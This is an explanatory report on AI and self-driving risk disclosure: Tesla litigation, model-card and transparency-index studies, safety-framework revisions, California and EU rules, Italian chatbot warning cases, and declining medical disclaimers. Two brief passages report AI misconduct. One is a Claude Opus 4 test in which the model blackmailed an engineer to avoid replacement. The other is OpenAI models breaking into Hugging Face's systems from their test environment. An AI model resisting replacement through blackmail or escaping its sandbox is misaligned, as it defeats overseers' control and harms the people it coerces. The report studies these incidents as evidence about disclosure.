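Buyers have had more trouble than the regulator, because they have to connect Tesla's statements to their own purchases. Several sued in September 2022, and in August 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed thousands of Californians who had paid for Full Self-Driving to bring their claims as a group. The group was limited to buyers who weren't bound by Tesla's arbitration agreement, either because they had opted out or because they had bought the package before Tesla introduced the agreement in May 2017.

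Lin also considered Tesla's argument that it had made the need for a driver "crystal clear" in its manuals and contracts, and had told buyers that full self-driving depended on testing and regulatory approval. Lin reasoned that the manuals described what the car could do at the time, whereas the lawsuit concerned the claim that the car's hardware would be enough for full self-driving later. A buyer could believe that claim and also understand that regulators had to approve the feature first, as a legal blog explains in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*.

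The harder issue was whether all the buyers had seen the hardware claim. Tesla doesn't run conventional television or magazine advertisements and sells directly to customers, so Lin inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package had read Tesla's description of it online. She did not make the same inference about Musk's promise of a coast-to-coast drive. Although he had more than 200 million followers on Twitter, one of his posts about the drive got around 2,000 engagements and another about 300.

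On 16 October 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Lin's order. They held that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not rule on whether the hardware claim was false, and the lawsuit continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

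Tesla makes an awkward pair of arguments in the two Californian cases. It argues against the DMV that every customer must have seen its warnings, but it argued successfully against the buyers that nobody could assume every customer had seen its hardware claim. Both could be true if the warnings appeared during the purchase and the hardware claim appeared on a page that buyers could skip. But anyone who paid for Full Self-Driving must have seen the name, which Cox found to be false.

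The Ninth Circuit's ruling could matter for AI developers that spread a message across web pages, interviews and social media posts. The more varied the channels, the harder it is for customers to prove they all received the same claim. A single customer may find it too expensive to sue over a few thousand dollars, let alone a monthly chatbot subscription.

### A complaint about software that buyers cannot use

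In November 2026, the South Korean consumer group Citizens United for Consumer Sovereignty prepared a complaint to the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. The group alleged that Tesla knew most of its cars in the country couldn't legally use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but charged people for it without telling them.

Only cars made in the United States qualify, because South Korea recognises American safety standards under a trade agreement. Tesla's country manager told parliament in October that these cars account for about 20% of the Teslas registered there. In 2025, 99% of the new Teslas sold in South Korea came from China and could not legally use the software. Tesla often charged a one-time fee of 9.043 million won, or about $6,700, for it.

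According to *Tesla Misled South Korean Customers About Automated-Driving Tech, Consumer Group Alleges* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, it is unclear how many owners of ineligible cars paid for the feature. The consumer group said that Tesla had advertised it as "coming soon" and posted a video filmed in South Korea, without making clear how few cars could use it. Tesla applied for certification of its Chinese-made cars only after the October hearing.

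Adding "Supervised" to the name does not address this complaint, because these buyers needed to know whether they could use the software at all, and the word only describes how drivers should use it. A developer can make a warning more prominent and still omit the fact that would have changed the customer's decision.

The allegations remain unproven. The commission had opened an investigation earlier in 2026 and received written answers from Tesla. In October, a South Korean court rejected a separate lawsuit in which owners sought refunds. Results have varied elsewhere, and InsideEVs reported that Tesla had defeated similar allegations in some countries.

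### From misleading advertising to crashes

Showing that an advertisement caused a crash also requires showing that the driver saw or heard the claim, believed it, and paid less attention because of it, and that a more attentive driver could have prevented the crash. The DMV alleged that overconfidence had contributed to dozens of crashes and several deaths, but Cox didn't need to establish any of those points to find the names misleading. Tesla's crash statistics can't establish them either, because they don't separate drivers who believed the advertising from those who didn't.

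Juries have reached different conclusions in crash cases. Justine Hsu suffered facial injuries in Los Angeles in 2019 when her Model S swerved off the road with Autopilot on. She sued Tesla for negligence, fraud and breach of contract. Tesla argued that she had not followed the manual, and Marquette University Law School noted that the manual told drivers not to use Autopilot in the setting where she was using it. In 2023 the jury found for Tesla in what appeared to be the first trial of its kind, Fortune (2023) reported. A jury can reject a claim because it blames the driver or doubts that the marketing affected what happened, so the verdict did not establish that the marketing was honest.

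The Benavides case also involved a driver who ignored the instructions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a new Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described the road as two-lane, undivided and rural, a type on which Tesla's instructions ruled out using Autopilot. McGee bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

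The plaintiffs said that McGee had relied on Autopilot to slow down or stop for objects in the car's path, that Autopilot's design was defective, and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla pointed to the manual and the on-screen prompts, and said that it expected drivers to follow them and obey the law. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025). Her ruling allowed the jury to consider the accusation but did not decide whether it was true.

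In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). The jury therefore did not accept that Tesla's warnings made the driver solely responsible, even though he had plainly ignored them.

The 33% in the verdict is Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash as a whole, so it doesn't show how much jurors attributed to marketing, warnings or design. A name could have influenced their view of whether the warnings were adequate. They could also have decided that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't intended for, whatever its name. Engadget's *Tesla sues California DMV after it banned the term 'Autopilot'* therefore goes too far in describing the verdict as largely about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

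The Hsu and Benavides verdicts can't be used to estimate how often marketing contributes to crashes, because the juries heard different evidence and Tesla has settled many other crash lawsuits before a verdict. Settlements may compensate victims, but they don't produce a public finding about what went wrong.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million on the figures above. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law. Punitive damages make up about 82% of the award, so the appeal will largely determine whether the verdict gives developers a much stronger financial reason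 to prevent over-reliance than the California case did.

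## Content studies of model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

AI developers put most of what they disclose about risk into long documents. Researchers have analysed thousands of these documents to find out what developers include and leave out.

### From a two-page card to a long report

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases an AI model should attach a one- or two-page record. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, so the idea came largely from inside a developer. The proposal was a response to failures discovered only after companies had put their models into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

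The proposed card has nine sections. The first names the developer, partly so readers can infer possible conflicts of interest, and others cover matters such as the model's intended uses, its test data and its results. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups, for example by age and skin type, because a good average can hide frequent failures for a minority. They also wanted a list of unsuitable uses, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. But they didn't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

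System cards extend the model card to cover the product around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the concept. Meta argued that risk depends on the whole system, including the data and the product, so a card about the model alone is not enough. It published 22 cards that explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for technical reports on their new models, while Microsoft publishes transparency notes and Google mostly publishes model cards. Because these documents have no common structure, a buyer comparing two products may find different tests under different headings.

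Many developers published model cards but left out the sections that might discourage users. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in October 2022. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. The average card was 191 words long. The 100 most downloaded models had fuller cards, but only 39% of them had a limitations section. About 89% of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production".

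These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues searched for keywords, so they may have missed limitations that developers described in other terms. A missing section doesn't necessarily reflect a conflict of interest, because Hugging Face's research had found that users considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write.

### Measuring how much companies disclose

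The best-known survey of large developers is an annual index that American researchers began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering one thing a company might disclose, such as the source of its training data or how people use its model. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

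The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, and dropped five of the 14 scored the previous year. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5, so those two companies account for less than a third of the fall.

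How the researchers collected information also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports, and many used them to disclose new information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven companies submitted reports in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company that doesn't submit a report can lose points for information it might have been willing to disclose.

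Six companies that were in both editions lost points:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, and harder indicators probably explain some of the rest, so the index is stronger evidence that companies disclose little than that they disclose much less than before. The evidence of a decline is clearer where a company stopped publishing a particular fact. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated its finding of a decline.

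Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places. A possible explanation from economic theory is that corporate buyers can employ specialists who know which evidence to ask for, and most consumers can't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from being highly transparent.

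A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Many of the indicators concern matters such as training data and computing power, which would not help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot's medical answer. The finding more relevant to users is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can do well on them without being more reliable.

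### Which harms developers leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant the subject was not mentioned, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

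Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference in candour because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on each subject. A journal article about bias will describe its bias test in detail, whereas a developer's launch report must cover many subjects. The developers' low scores are still informative on their own, since an average below 1 means they typically offered less than a vague mention.

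The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit groups that build models. Their answers help to explain why developers cover some subjects better than others:

| Subject | What developers reported | Explanations from interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and other sensitive content | More than on any other subject | It is easier to measure, and it threatens a company's reputation |
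| Bias and stereotypes | Less over time | It depends on context, and in the current political climate "it's something we downplay" |
| Energy use and emissions | Much less after the third quarter of 2023 | Companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" |
| Conditions of data workers and content moderators | Nothing in 92% of reports | The subject gets little attention and is hard to measure |

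The decline in environmental reporting is the most suspicious of these results, because developers had already shown that they could do it. Difficulty in measuring could better explain why they don't report on moderators' working conditions. One company interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is direct evidence that a secondary interest affects what a developer chooses to find out, although ten interviews can't show how common this is.

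The profit motive doesn't fully explain thin reporting, since reports from non-profits scored 0.56 on average, the same as those from companies. One interviewee thought that non-profits evaluate less because they have fewer resources. A company that can afford the tests may therefore publish a report as thin as that of a non-profit that can't, but for a different reason, and readers can't tell which reason applies.

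Outsiders can partly make up for developers' silence about bias or offensive content by testing the model themselves. But testing can't show them where the training data came from, what training cost or how moderators were treated, because only the developer has the records. Even estimating emissions requires knowing how much computing power the developer used and where, and one interviewee complained that some computing suppliers won't reveal a data centre's zip code. A developer can't plausibly claim to know nothing about its own electricity use or suppliers, so under the theory of unravelling, readers should treat silence on these subjects as bad news.

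Developers often publish test results without the details others would need to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt wording or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, so readers usually had no second figure to compare with the developer's.

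### Promises in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after an AI safety summit in Seoul in 2024. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

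Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score against their standards is not surprising. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion. This suggests that inexperience is not the only obstacle. They work for SaferAI, an organisation that advocates this kind of risk management and helped to develop the criteria. They scored written commitments rather than conduct, and a company could be more careful than its framework requires.

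Many of the commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an action as important as pausing development, and none scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some judged a risk against what competitors had already released. If every company does this, the standard can fall without any company visibly breaking a promise.

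### How companies change the promises

When companies revise their safety frameworks, most describe the changes in a changelog or an announcement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change those descriptions disclosed. The study compared successive versions of the frameworks and traced 710 commitments. It counted a change as material if it altered what the company had promised, for example by narrowing the scope of a test or turning "must" into "may".

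Suppose a framework requires outside experts to test every new model, and the next version makes this optional. If the company says it has made outside testing optional, the change is announced. If it says only that it has updated its approach to outside testing, the change is partly announced, because readers can't tell whether the requirement became stricter or looser. If it describes other changes but doesn't mention outside testing, the change is silent.

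Zhu calculated two rates of silent revision:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight of the revisions he traced came with a changelog or an announcement, and together they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392).

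In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this change. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from one of its danger thresholds, and its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

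Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu did not conclude that companies were hiding anything, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Either way, anyone who relies on the company's summary will think the framework is stricter than it is.

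The 64% figure warrants some caution because it excludes the most openly documented changes, five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). It also depends on how finely Zhu divided the text. When he counted whole sections rather than individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

Zhu, the only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and checked it, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, but seldom about whether the company had mentioned it at all. The lenient rate of 30% is therefore the more dependable figure. Zhu published the documents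 and coding sheets, so critics can repeat the work.

### What California and the EU require

California and the European Union have made these documents part of the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office.

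| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | The public | The AI Office |
| Duty after a change | New version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Updated version within five business days, with a changelog on how and why it changed |
| Misleading statements | Illegal if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Fines for misleading the AI Office when it asks for information |
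| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's ban on misleading statements comes closest to regulating how developers educate the public about risk. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its most advanced models or how it manages them. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a false claim about how often a chatbot misreads blood tests would normally fall outside the ban. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

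Both sets of rules allow a company to describe its changes in general terms. Zhu proposed also requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. His strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for revisions afterwards. The revisions were too few to show that the law made any difference, but nothing suggests that it reduced silent changes.

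By punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks, SB 53 could encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, unless regulators or customers demand more precise commitments. A company that makes precise promises is easier to prosecute than one that says it may consider taking action.

### Alleged breaches

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The dispute depended on whether the framework's wording required those safeguards only for models able to work with a certain degree of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous, and added that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Fortune (2026).

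The Midas Project argued that, in any case, OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 requires very little beyond honesty, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. The state attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the law.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from outside their test environment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

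In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A trial could make internal records public and let outsiders compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the public, as the tobacco lawsuits did.

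European regulators gained their main powers on 2 August 2026. They can now evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the incidents at AI companies had become the first test of the new powers (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

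The Hugging Face incident also showed how much regulators still depend on what developers choose to tell them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the post, but regulators who rely on such disclosures can't know about incidents that companies keep to themselves.

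### When developers publish bad news

System cards do include results that are unfavorable to the developer. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, included results from a test of factual questions about public figures. o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand why. Customers could learn from the card that the newer models were worse in a way that matters to most users, but not whether OpenAI had also tested them on medical or legal questions and left out the results.

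Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published a month later, described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails said that the replacement shared its values, the model still tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of trials. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't indicate how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use. Still, the decision to publish it suggests that Anthropic wanted to do more than reassure people.

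These cards are good evidence that developers disclose some information that doesn't help sales. They also show that a developer can be candid about test results without being transparent in general. The transparency index assessed OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and placed both in its middle group, partly because developers disclosed so little about their training data and how people use their models.

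### Who can read a system card

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages long, but Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had about 120 pages. At 400 words a page, a person reading 240 words a minute would need more than three hours to finish it, and would have another card to read when the next model came out. To understand it, a reader would also need to know what the tests measure and which results are unusual.

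A long card makes it harder to criticise a developer for omissions and harder for users to find what they need. It can still be useful, because specialists can read it on behalf of others. Journalists reported the blackmail test widely, for example, and many people who never opened the card heard about it. But journalists are less likely to pick out an undramatic result, such as a modest increase in errors on one kind of question, even if it affects far more users.

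A shorter version would reach more people, but if the developer chooses what goes into it, the conflict of interest affects the summary even when the full report is complete. Reuel, Chim and colleagues offer an alternative in their *Evaluation Cards*, which present the same evidence differently to researchers and to other readers. But they consulted engineers, evaluators and policy workers rather than ordinary chatbot users.

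Researchers also know little about what people do after reading a card. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately relative to 92 similar models. The result gives developers a commercial reason to document their models, but downloads don't measure whether anyone noticed the limitations or used the models more carefully.

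## Warnings and disclaimers inside chatbots

Chatbot users are more likely to see a notice near the chat box, or a warning within an answer, than a system card.

Developers use similar wording in their notices and terms of use. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* compared several developers' terms. xAI and OpenAI ask users not to treat output as their only source of facts or as professional advice, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate". Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, carries the notice "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses". None of these warnings names a task the chatbot does badly or gives an error rate.

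Google has said that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, will prompt people to seek expert advice when they should. The Guardian journalist Andrew Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no such disclaimer when medical advice first appeared. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Gregory that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust, and that users may misjudge their symptoms or leave out something important. A notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't cover these user errors, because even a faultless system can give bad advice if someone forgets to mention a drug they are taking.

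### Microsoft's "entertainment" clause

Microsoft described Copilot as entertainment in its terms, while other developers warn about errors without labeling their products that way. ITPro found similar wording in Microsoft's terms as far back as 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson called the wording "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing, and said the company would change it in the next update. But Microsoft had kept the entertainment clause when it rewrote the terms in October 2025 to make them "clearer and simpler".

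It is unclear whether the entertainment clause is still in force. Microsoft revised its Services Agreement, the general contract for its consumer products, on 30 September 2026. The Copilot entry in *Updates*, Microsoft's summary of the revision, lists a new section name and a clarification of which versions the agreement applies to. The summary doesn't show whether the clause changed, because the clause is in the separate Copilot terms.

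The clause never covered every product called Copilot. TechRound (2026) contrasted the clause with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as a workplace assistant, but the terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app or service adopts them. If someone uses one Copilot at work and another at home, only one may therefore have come with a warning against relying on it.

Microsoft's advice to home users was also inconsistent. *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer (Copilot)*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, records a clause that told people not to rely on AI content "exclusively". In the Copilot terms, Microsoft told them not to rely on the chatbot for important advice at all, but also to check its information "before you make decisions or act". Someone who asks Copilot about a blood test and then confirms the answer with a doctor has followed the first and third instructions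 but arguably not the second.

### Three cases in Italy

Italy's consumer authority has examined how prominently and clearly chatbot companies warn their users. It opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025 and another in September into ScaleUp, a Turkish company that sells access to several developers' chatbots through the app Nova AI. A third case concerned Le Chat, from the French developer Mistral.

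| Service | What the authority alleged | What the company agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The notice in the chat window was vague and only in English | Show a permanent notice in Italian, add another for sensitive questions, translate its terms and work on reducing hallucinations |
| Le Chat | Warnings in the terms and help centre were too hard to find | Show a notice in the chat window, make the terms easier to reach, and translate the terms, website and help centre |
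| Nova AI | It had no warning about hallucinations, and customers couldn't easily tell which AI models they would get | Show a permanent notice in Italian and explain that the app only passes on answers from other chatbots |

DeepSeek's original notice was "AI-generated, for reference only". The homepage, registration page and login page had no warning. Its terms mentioned errors, but users could only find this out by scrolling to the bottom of the homepage and opening a legal document in English, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*.

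The authority argued that people need to know about hallucinations before they choose a chatbot. Under Italian law, this choice counts as a consumer decision even when the service is free. The authority added that people who wrongly trust the answers may make bad decisions about their health, money or legal affairs. It relied on ordinary consumer law. The law firm BDK Advokati noted that the EU's AI Act would not itself have required DeepSeek or ScaleUp to warn users about hallucinations.

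The authority complained that DeepSeek hadn't told users about hallucinations. DeepSeek replied that no developer has found a way to eliminate them, and that it met its duties by continually improving its data and technology. This would be a reasonable defence against a complaint about the errors themselves, but it doesn't justify failing to tell users about them. Users need a clear warning even more if nobody can eliminate the errors.

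Mistral had given users the information, so its case depended on where they could find it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm concluded in *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026) that companies must warn people when and where the risk arises, which here means during the conversation. By that standard, a developer can't rely on a sentence in its terms of use to inform the public.

The Italian Competition Authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025 and gave the company 90 days to carry them out. On 30 April, it announced that it had closed all three cases without finding that any of the companies had broken the law, so the allegations remain unproven (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). The companies also agreed to tell people, before they register or pay, that the content may be unreliable and that they should check it.

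Regulators disagreed about who should handle such cases. The competition authority asked Italy's communications regulator for an opinion on DeepSeek, but the regulator declined. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, the communications regulator thought that DeepSeek might qualify as an intermediary service under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces. The competition authority objected that web search is only an optional feature of DeepSeek and consumer law applies in any case.

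The commitments clearly improved on a vague English notice for Italian speakers. They bind only these three companies, though GALA expected others to take note. The new standing notices are still generic. DeepSeek's reads, "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies", but anyone who verified every answer would lose most of the benefit of asking.

DeepSeek's additional notice for legal, medical and financial questions is more promising because it appears in the conversation when someone asks one. However, it depends on the topic rather than the chance of a mistake, so a person who asks what a common painkiller is for would see the same notice as someone who asks about a rare drug interaction.

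### Fewer disclaimers in medical answers

While Italy was pressing for permanent notices, chatbots were including fewer disclaimers in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each of 17 language models the same 500 medical questions three times between February and April 2025. They collected the questions from common internet searches and divided them equally among symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results.

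The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model said it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The years below are the models' release years.

| Year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models from five developers | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

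The figure for 2022 comes from a single OpenAI model, so it can't represent the industry. Sharma and colleagues estimated a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year by fitting a trend line to only four yearly averages. One model also dominates the 2024 average: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If each of the nine models counted equally, as the averages for 2023 and 2025 imply, the other eight averaged about 1.3%.

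Comparing only OpenAI's models gives better evidence of a decline, because it removes the differences between companies. The rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They reported that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%. Disclaimers on images still became less common, but the 2025 rate was probably higher than 1.05%.

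The definition of a disclaimer affects the results too. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to consult a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's limits. An answer that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would therefore count as having no disclaimer, although it would be far more useful than "I am an AI". OpenAI says physicians influenced this kind of advice, specifically how urgently its model sends people to a clinician. A developer could have replaced disclaimers with better referrals, and the study would have recorded only the drop in disclaimers.

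The researchers tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, so they didn't see any standing notice that an app displays. They also tested models that developers have since replaced. Gregory's later finding about AI Overviews suggests that medical disclaimers can be missing when people need them, but it doesn't include a rate to compare with 0.97%.

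### Commercial pressure or better answers?

Developers may have dropped disclaimers because their models had improved. For the medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate models included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). If a model answers nearly every question correctly but adds a warning each time, most of the warnings will be false alarms, and people may learn to ignore them.

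But newer models are usually more accurate, so accuracy and disclaimers could both have changed over time without one causing the other. The correlation was strong for mammograms but not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images. Sharma and colleagues didn't report a similar comparison for the 500 written questions, which produced the 26.3% and 0.97% figures.

Commercial pressure is the other plausible explanation. Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't a doctor may be tedious to read, and a company that wants people to ask more health questions has a reason to remove them. Sharma and colleagues suggested that fluency and user engagement may take priority over disclaimers in language models. But they had no access to the companies' decisions and acknowledged that they couldn't attribute the decline to any particular design change.

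Neither explanation fully accounts for which subjects received disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous. Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. OpenAI may have worried more about harmful conversations on mental health, or the model may have learned the pattern from its training data.

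Both explanations could be correct. A developer whose model has improved can remove an annoying warning more safely, and it still has a commercial reason to do so. To justify this to users, it would need to publish the model's error rate on each kind of question before and after the change. Better average accuracy isn't enough, because users who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

### Do notices change what people do?

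Losing disclaimers matters less if nobody acted on them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages on finance, medicine and AI. The passages had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had none. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

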